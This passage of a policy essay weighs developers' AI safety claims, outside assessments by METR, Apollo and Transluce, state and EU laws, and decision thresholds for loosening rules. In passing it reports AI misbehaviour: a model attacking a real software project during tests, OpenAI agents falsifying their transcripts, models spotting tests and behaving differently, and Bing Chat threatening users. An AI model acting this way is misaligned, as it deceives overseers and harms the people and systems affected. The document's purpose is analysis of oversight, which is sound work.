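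How much weight a developer's claims deserve also depends on how much access outsiders have to the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a less capable model. These safeguards may have been sensible, but they made it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's claims about the model.

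Replication by a rival is valuable because the rival would gain from finding a fault. Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI used one of the company's models to judge how 15 models from four developers responded to WildChat conversations. Eleven of the 15 also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models.

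That is impressive agreement between competitors, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may mostly reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than the rare and serious failures Petri is meant to find. If so, the rivals have confirmed each other's measurements without showing that those measurements capture alignment. In an earlier exchange, Anthropic judged two of OpenAI's reasoning models to be as well aligned as its own or better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Praise for a competitor is more credible than praise for one's own product, but rivals may share an interest in persuading governments that the whole industry is safe.

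The remaining sign is a record of earlier claims that held up, but there is no good recent example. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a single round, and METR has only begun to compare Anthropic's reports with internal evidence. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the kind of misbehavior Anthropic calls agentic misalignment had fallen to "essentially 0" in its models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six months later, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests. The attack shows that readers should not have taken success on Anthropic's own measure as a forecast for later models, though Leike may have been right about the earlier ones.

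### Claims of danger

People can also gain from raising alarm. Campaigners can attract donations, and evaluators can attract work and attention. A developer that calls its model dangerous may convince investors that the model is powerful, or encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Readers should therefore ask whether the speaker benefits from a warning, as they would with a reassurance.

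Suppose a campaign group warns about 95% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. A reader who thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate to only about 23% after the group warns about it. A warning from a group that rarely issues one should count for much more, and so should reassurance from a group that usually warns.

Soares objected to Anthropic's "best-aligned" claim because he thought the company had only trained away the visible signs of strategic thinking toward unwanted actions (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*). He would probably have objected to almost any such claim, so his objection alone is weak evidence against this one. His argument still deserves attention because readers can judge it without trusting him.

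Warnings are easier to check when they are specific. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, out of general caution, and the model turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz contrasts this with Anthropic's decision in 2026 not to release Mythos Preview to the public because, the company said, the model could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The companies that make that software could check whether the reported flaws were real.

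Some claims of danger are easier to prove than claims of safety, because one repeatable failure proves that a model can fail, while no number of successes proves that it can't. But a failure in a contrived scenario may be poor evidence of how often the model misbehaves in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behavior into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A model that recognizes a test may treat the scenario as fiction and play along. So readers should ask how many scenarios the researchers tried before finding the alarming one, just as they would ask a developer about its failed tests.

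A warning can also be wrong when the person giving it has nothing obvious to gain. Leike wrote an alarmed memo about misalignment for his colleagues in 2025, but later said it "didn't age well".

### Whether this discards the best-informed testimony

One objection is that developers' staff know their models better than anyone else. They have seen the failed experiments, training data and unreleased models. Policymakers who discount what they say may end up trusting commentators who know very little.

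The likelihood ratio already accounts for what insiders know. An outsider who has never examined a model is about as likely to call it aligned when it isn't as when it is, so the outsider's opinion has a ratio close to 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The developer's announcement in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.8, despite the company's stake in the answer. A policymaker should therefore give more weight to a biased expert than to an impartial person with no evidence, and more still to an expert with less at stake.

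Individual researchers' estimates of the risk show that insiders also disagree with each other, so a company's official position can leave out much of what its staff think. Hubinger wrote the first version of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues at Anthropic and published an adaptation about a month later. Someone writing for colleagues has less reason to reassure customers or regulators. Tobacco and oil companies were also more candid about the dangers of their products in internal documents than in public statements.

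A poll of AI companies' employees would probably overstate how optimistic experts are, because people who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to join and more likely to leave. A poll of people who work for campaign groups would be skewed the other way.

Suspecting that developers are biased also does not refute their arguments. In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025), a critic of the company suspected that its employees had biased reasons for thinking the risk was low. But after years of debating them, the critic had found it harder than expected to make a decisive case against their views, and wanted to argue about the details instead. Policymakers can do the same by asking insiders why they hold their views, which results worried them most, and what they expect the next model to do.

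Developers have to keep some of their evidence confidential because publishing it would expose users' conversations or help an attacker. A company that cites such evidence when asking policymakers to relax a rule can still show it to an outside examiner with no stake in the decision. If the company refuses without a good reason, policymakers should treat the refusal as a sign that the evidence may be weaker than the company claims.

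## Independent assessment and what the law requires

An outside assessment tests a developer's claim only if the assessors have a fair chance of proving it wrong. They need access to the evidence, freedom to publish what they find, independence from the company, and enough skill and time. In 2026 the leading American AI companies began inviting assessors to work inside their offices. The companies still set most of the terms, and no American statute requires them to admit assessors.

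### What assessors need

Until recently, companies mostly gave outside testers only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, points out that a model may do serious harm while the company's own staff use it, long before release. The finished model may also recognize that it is being tested, and much of the risk depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. Apollo says testing a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

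Someone assessing the bookkeeper's agent would therefore want its training records, which would show that the grader had compared only the two totals. They would also want to talk to the engineers, who might know about the problem without having written it down. Even then, the company could hand over only the records most favorable to it. Assessors who cannot search the company's records themselves can tell whether its conclusion follows from what they were given, but not whether other records contradict it.

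An assessor who is not allowed to publish can help a company fix its faults, but legislators cannot use the findings to decide whether to believe the company. Most arrangements allow publication with conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but without a deadline, a company could postpone bad news by fixing the problem slowly.

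The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random group of plants, they assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

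AI assessors can depend on the companies they assess even when those companies don't pay them. METR acknowledges that the companies it works with have given it access and free tokens, the computing credit needed to run their models. An evaluator that loses access can no longer do this work, so it has some reason to avoid offending the company.

Assessors also need to know enough about training frontier models to notice what is missing, and many of the people who know that much work for the developers. Assessors with only a few weeks may have to accept the company's explanation of an odd result because they have no time to test others.

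### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than how well its models were aligned. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews.

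Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of its training, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to run the unreleased models itself. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

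Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence is less precise than "twice as fast" suggests.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
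| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this highly uncertain. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

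Someone who thinks the true figure is 1.3 could accept everything in the table. METR prefers 2 partly because of evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

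METR had negotiated the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such statements, readers could not have told whether the redactions hid anything important.

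Three other details show how independence can weaken. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR reached any conclusion. A member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also warned that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

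METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

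Anthropic could fairly reply that it had considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. Its public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company had been. That mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

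On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in its amended IPO filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that the review caused the statement, but it did give outsiders a reason to ask about the threshold.

A similar disagreement had arisen in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

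### Whether the same approach would work for alignment

Comparing a company's public summary with its private evidence should work as well for claims about alignment as for claims about research speed. If a developer announced that its model "rarely" deceived users, an assessor with the private figures could say whether "rarely" meant one conversation in a million or one in a thousand. This comparison takes far less time than testing the model from scratch, and it catches selective wording that outsiders cannot detect.

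Records are less reliable evidence of alignment than of the pace of research. When models improve faster, their benchmark scores rise even if someone tries to hide it. But a misaligned model may behave well in most of the transcripts a company keeps, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. METR could estimate the pace of research without running Anthropic's unreleased models, but an alignment assessor who cannot run a model cannot test it in the situations most likely to make it misbehave.

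Companies also have a weaker excuse for withholding evidence about alignment than evidence about how they sped up their research. Explaining a speedup gives competitors some of what they need to copy it, while reporting how often a model disobeyed its users does not. Companies' motives are also clearer when the subject is alignment. A claim of rapid research progress can impress investors but also alarm regulators, whereas a company seeking looser rules has a clear incentive to report that its model is safe.

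### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these agreements as pilots.

METR's task bears most directly on alignment. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Within the agreed limits, it can choose what to look for and experiment on saved versions of the model. It will also probably test OpenAI's monitoring again, which would give it a chance to check earlier fixes. A three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected live systems, but METR had not verified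 the patches, according to Bot Mutiny.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it has happened when staff used the models, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. Negative answers to the first three questions and a positive answer to the last would be good evidence for OpenAI's safety argument, and each of those answers is a specific claim that Apollo could disprove.

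Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may still make models safer, but they will be weaker evidence for a skeptical regulator than METR's or Apollo's.

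Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete account of the terms. OpenAI will pay for computing but not for Transluce's work, and the staff Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval. The assessors can see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, many past transcripts, and safety case documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

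If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings and can delay a release, which is a real safeguard if its members use that power. But no one outside OpenAI's structure can settle a dispute.

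OpenAI's protocol also has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving directly between an assessor and the company it examines. The job offer at Anthropic shows why such rules are useful, but they would not reduce the assessors' shared interest in being invited back.

Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. More seriously, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal OpenAI test, so this rule could keep the public from learning about the kind of system that most needs checking. A published finding that OpenAI's tests work well on released models would not show that they work on stronger ones.

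Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule keeps gossip out of a public report, but it also lets OpenAI suppress true testimony that Apollo can't corroborate. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

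The assessors cannot speak freely with staff, either. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said talking with staff helps assessors "find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

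Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise by November. Even so, the pilots are a large improvement on testing a finished model for a few days. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access may achieve little if the findings do not influence a company's decisions. The published terms do not require OpenAI to stop training if an assessor finds something alarming.

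### What governments can require

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can end them. The laws in force go furthest in requiring disclosure.

| Rule | Disclosure | Proof of safety | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, to the public and the state | No | No, but large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, including incidents within 72 hours | No | No required audit; a new state office oversees developers |
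| EU code of practice | Yes, mostly to regulators | Partly: developers must justify why the risks are acceptable | Usually, with exceptions |
| US early-access framework | To the government, voluntarily | Not formally | By the government, before release |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to CIO Dive, these large developers must disclose how they manage risks. They must also follow the plans they publish. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a source of information that the company does not control.

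The law's most useful provision for judging unverified claims is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. But a prosecutor would need to find out that a statement was false. A company could also comply while describing an estimate of 1.97 as "less than 2". The law applies only above a fixed amount of computing, so it could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

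New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that prohibition was dropped in negotiations with the governor. It would have let the state punish a developer for releasing an unsafe model, rather than only for hiding information about one, though it would not have required approval before release.

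The European Union's code comes closest to requiring companies to have their safety claims checked. A company that signs it must send regulators a report on each of its most capable models, explaining why it considers the serious risks acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally examine the model too, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become common while so few people can do the work. Signing is optional, but following the code is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models with fines, demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it, including experts the developer would not have chosen.

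The US federal arrangement is the hardest to classify. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers may therefore have to satisfy officials without knowing the standard, and the public cannot tell how demanding a test a released model passed.

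Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

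Critics rightly point out that without a required qualification, a company could hire a friendly consultant who knows little about AI and call the result an independent assessment. But a strict license could shut out small research groups, which have done some of the best work so far, before anyone knows which qualifications matter. Gujarat's auditors already had the state's approval when they filed false readings. Their work improved because the plants no longer chose and paid them. A law could do the same for AI by having a public body assign assessors from a qualified list and pay them from a fee on all large developers, with a second team repeating some of the work.

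### Evidence that would help rivals

A government that demanded full publication could make AI more dangerous. If Anthropic's redacted evidence shows which methods sped up its research, publishing it could let competitors, including careless ones, copy them. Detailed accounts of a monitoring system could help attackers evade it, and future models might learn about it from their training data. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret. It decides what to redact for either reason, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions protect the public rather than its lead over competitors.

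A redacted report is least useful to readers who distrust the company or the assessor, and they are the ones who most need convincing. Readers who trust METR can reasonably adopt its estimate, but those who don't have only the public benchmarks, which are consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to a near tripling.

One remedy is to let government evaluators with security clearances see everything and report their conclusions. American drug regulators already receive companies' confidential data and are forbidden to reveal trade secrets. Cleared evaluators would not need a company's invitation, and they could face criminal penalties for leaks. Their salaries would have to compete with those at AI companies, and the public would still have to trust their conclusions without seeing all the evidence. An administration that wanted to favor a company, or to use its methods for military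 purposes, could also misuse what the evaluators learned. Sharing the evidence with legislators from both parties would reduce that risk. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that Congress should see METR's full report.

In a dispute between two companies, a judge can let each side's lawyers and outside experts read the other side's confidential documents while keeping those documents from the companies' own staff. A regulator could likewise let a critic of the developer nominate one member of the assessment team. If that person saw the full evidence and agreed with the rest of the team, this would persuade many people whom METR's word alone would not. If they disagreed, the public would at least learn that the evidence was open to dispute.

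Secrets about training also lose value as competitors catch up, so a law could require companies to release redacted evidence after, say, 18 months. That would be too late for a decision about the current model, but it would show whether an assessor's earlier judgments had been fair, which would give assessors a reason to be careful. Companies can publish other evidence immediately without telling rivals how to train a model, including how often the model broke explicit rules, how many cases an assessor examined and which requests for access the company refused.

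## How certain policymakers should be before they act

A government that hears of a technical solution can make the mistake of loosening a rule when the solution does not work, or of keeping the rule when it does. Better evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but governments usually have to decide before the evidence is complete. How sure they should be that the solution works before they loosen the rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

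### A threshold for loosening a rule

Suppose that loosening a rule gains society *B* if the solution is real and loses it *L* if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the solution is real, loosening has an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. It is worthwhile only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If *L* equals *B*, the government should loosen the rule once the solution is more likely than not to be real. If *L* is fifty times *B*, the probability that it is real should exceed 50/51, or about 98%.

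In the earlier example of a developer announcing success, an independent check raised a policymaker's estimate to 80%. That estimate would justify loosening a rule only if *L* were less than four times *B*. The same evidence could justify shorter tests for a bookkeeping agent, whose mistakes an accountant can correct, but fall far short of justifying an end to a ban on superintelligence.

*L* is an average over what might happen if the solution fails. If a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 times *B*, but only one false solution in 20 would lead to one, *L* is 50 times *B*. Two officials who agree about the evidence can therefore need very different levels of confidence. An official who agrees with Garriga-Alonso that developers will catch faults in time will set *L* low, while one who agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody would survive the first serious failure will set it extremely high.

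Setting *L* at infinity doesn't work, though, because nothing short of certainty would then justify loosening a rule meant to prevent extinction. And if the rule itself had a tiny chance of causing extinction, say by provoking a nuclear war, the losses would be infinite on both sides and the formula would give no answer. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God.

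People can also overestimate *B*. A government that keeps a rule this year can drop it next year, so it may be giving up only one year of the benefits.

### Reversibility, waiting and rivals

The threshold is lower if the government can undo its decision. Suppose officials had a 90% chance of noticing a failure and withdrawing permission before it did serious damage. That would cut *L* from 50 times *B* to about 5 times *B*, which would lower the threshold from 98% to 83%. But officials have to be able to withdraw permission in practice as well as in law. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a minister might hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals depend on.

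Waiting is worthwhile only if the government could learn something that would change its decision. Suppose it is 80% sure that a solution is real, *L* is 50 times *B*, and a year-long study would pass 90% of real solutions and 10% of false ones. A pass would raise the probability to about 97%, still below the threshold. The government would keep the rule whatever the result, so the study would not help with this decision.

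If a better study passed only 1% of false solutions, a pass would raise the probability to 99.7%, and the government could loosen the rule. Loosening it immediately would have an expected loss of 9.2*B*, whereas waiting for the study and acting on its result would have an expected gain of 0.62*B*, minus any losses from the year's delay.

This assumes that the rule stays in force during the study. A government that instead waits for evidence before imposing a rule may run out of time. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell distinguishes the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier moment, after which too little time remains to learn how to keep control. He says most of the people he talks to think the earlier moment has already passed.

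A restriction can itself be dangerous, because careless rivals may pull ahead or the body enforcing it may gain too much power. Suppose these dangers add an expected harm of *R*, which loosening the restriction would avoid whether or not the solution was real. The threshold then becomes (*L* − *R*)/(*L* + *B*). If *L* is 50 times *B* and *R* is 25 times *B*, the threshold falls from 98% to 49%. If *R* is larger than *L*, the government should loosen the restriction even if it is sure the solution is false.

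*R* should include only the harm that the restriction adds, since careless rivals would be dangerous without it. A large *R* may be a reason to change the restriction rather than lift it. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, a rule that bound every company would reduce the danger from rivals, but it would also need a stronger enforcer, which would increase the danger Belrose feared.

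### Who has to prove what

The level of certainty that justifies a rule is the same whether the rule is already in force or only proposed, apart from the expense and disruption of changing it. In practice, people disagree so much about the probabilities that they often argue instead about the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive.

Russell puts the burden of proof on developers. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he called for "upfront proof as we do for medicines, and airplanes, and nuclear power plants". He thinks people are entitled to have a serious danger reduced to an acceptable level before they are exposed to it. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), he said that rules are effective only if obeying them guarantees this reduction, and that the acceptable level of risk for human extinction is probably zero.

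In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Russell gave a less absolute figure. He said people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the danger from asteroids, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Koch's *Germansplaining* reports that he compared this with the one-in-ten risk that some chief executives acknowledge, which is ten million times higher. This compares an annual risk with what seems to be a total one, but even if the one-in-ten risk were spread over ten years, it would be about a million times Russell's figure.

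Because "safe" is too vague to prove, Russell would have developers prove that their systems will not cross specific red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Some politicians want a similar approach. In September 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna (2026) proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, with criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification.

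Companies object that they cannot make such confident statements about today's models. Russell answers with a story about an aviation industry that chose to breed giant birds instead of building airplanes. The birds eat their passengers or drop them in the ocean, and when the regulator asks for proof of safety, the breeders lobby to have the regulator abolished. He argues that companies chose a technology they cannot vouch for, and the public should not have to bear the consequences.

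That is persuasive about who should bear the burden of ignorance. But Russell's regulator could tell the breeders to build airplanes instead, while the AI Russell favors, designed to be uncertain about what people want, is by his own account still some distance from replacing today's chatbots. His rule would therefore work as a ban for some time. Nobody could use his figure as an ordinary pass mark either, because no amount of testing could demonstrate a risk that low. Russell himself testified that extinction risk is very difficult to quantify.

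Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on those who want restrictions. They start from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a 10% risk of extinction must therefore be able to explain where the 10% came from.

Some researchers argue that the risk of human extinction from AI can't be estimated reliably. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment and vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction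 by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%.

Policymakers can't tell whose estimates of AI risk to trust from forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence which was better. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it.

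A reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know that if the risk is so difficult to estimate. Their principle about freedom is incomplete because a liberal state also has a duty to protect people, and most of those who would die in an AI catastrophe never agreed to take the risk. But the principle is a strong objection to burdensome restrictions on systems whose failures people could survive.

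The threshold shows when each side's case is strongest. If *L* is fifty times *B*, developers must show a 98% probability that their solution is real, which in effect puts the burden of proof on them. If *B* is fifty times *L*, the threshold is only 2%, and those who want to keep the rule must show that the solution almost certainly fails. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". That would leave room for Sam Altman's view, reported in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026), that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. His view is reasonable for fraud or bad advice, but much less so for irreversible harm.

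A single probability can also hide how little anyone knows. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses the example of a die. You have seen three of its six sides, and one of those has a star. You might guess that the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. The evidence guarantees only one star, so the degree to which it supports rolling a star, which Lohn calls belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6, and the gap between belief and plausibility measures how much you don't know.

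Suppose the evidence about an alignment method is 70% in favor, 5% against and 25% ignorance. The belief that the method works is 70%, and the plausibility is 95%. If a rule's threshold is 80%, someone who puts the burden of proof on developers would use the lower figure and keep the rule, while someone who puts it on the government would use the higher one and loosen it. If the threshold is 98%, both would keep the rule. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. Policymakers could then see whether their choice depends on who bears the burden of proof.

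### Evidence-based AI policy

People similarly disagree about whether governments should regulate before harm has occurred. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In an article that year, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence of risk before they adopt policies that are hard to reverse.

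*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can stop people from collecting it. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A lack of past disasters can also mislead people, as nine successful flights did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

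Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, had helped run the company's campaign of delay. He later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

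These precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but they do not show that the case for restricting AI is as strong as the case against cigarettes was. By 1965 researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted the deaths, and nobody can do a comparable study of superintelligence. Governments have also acted on fears that proved wrong. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysis.

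Casper and colleagues criticize Bommasani and colleagues for setting vague goals, such as classifying the risks, and for not disclosing that five of their article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies. The two sides have since moved closer together. By 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy were also warning about the tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents. They wanted governments to produce better evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more to the public, and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

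Much of the remaining disagreement depends on the kind of rule being considered. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process rules.

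| What governments would find out | Goals |
|---|---|
| Which powerful systems exist | Registration of models; basic facts about each model and its intended behavior; reports on computing power |
| What could go wrong | A public institute that studies and tests AI; developers' own risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans for reducing risks |
| Whether developers could contain a failure | Reports on security; documented shutdown procedures |
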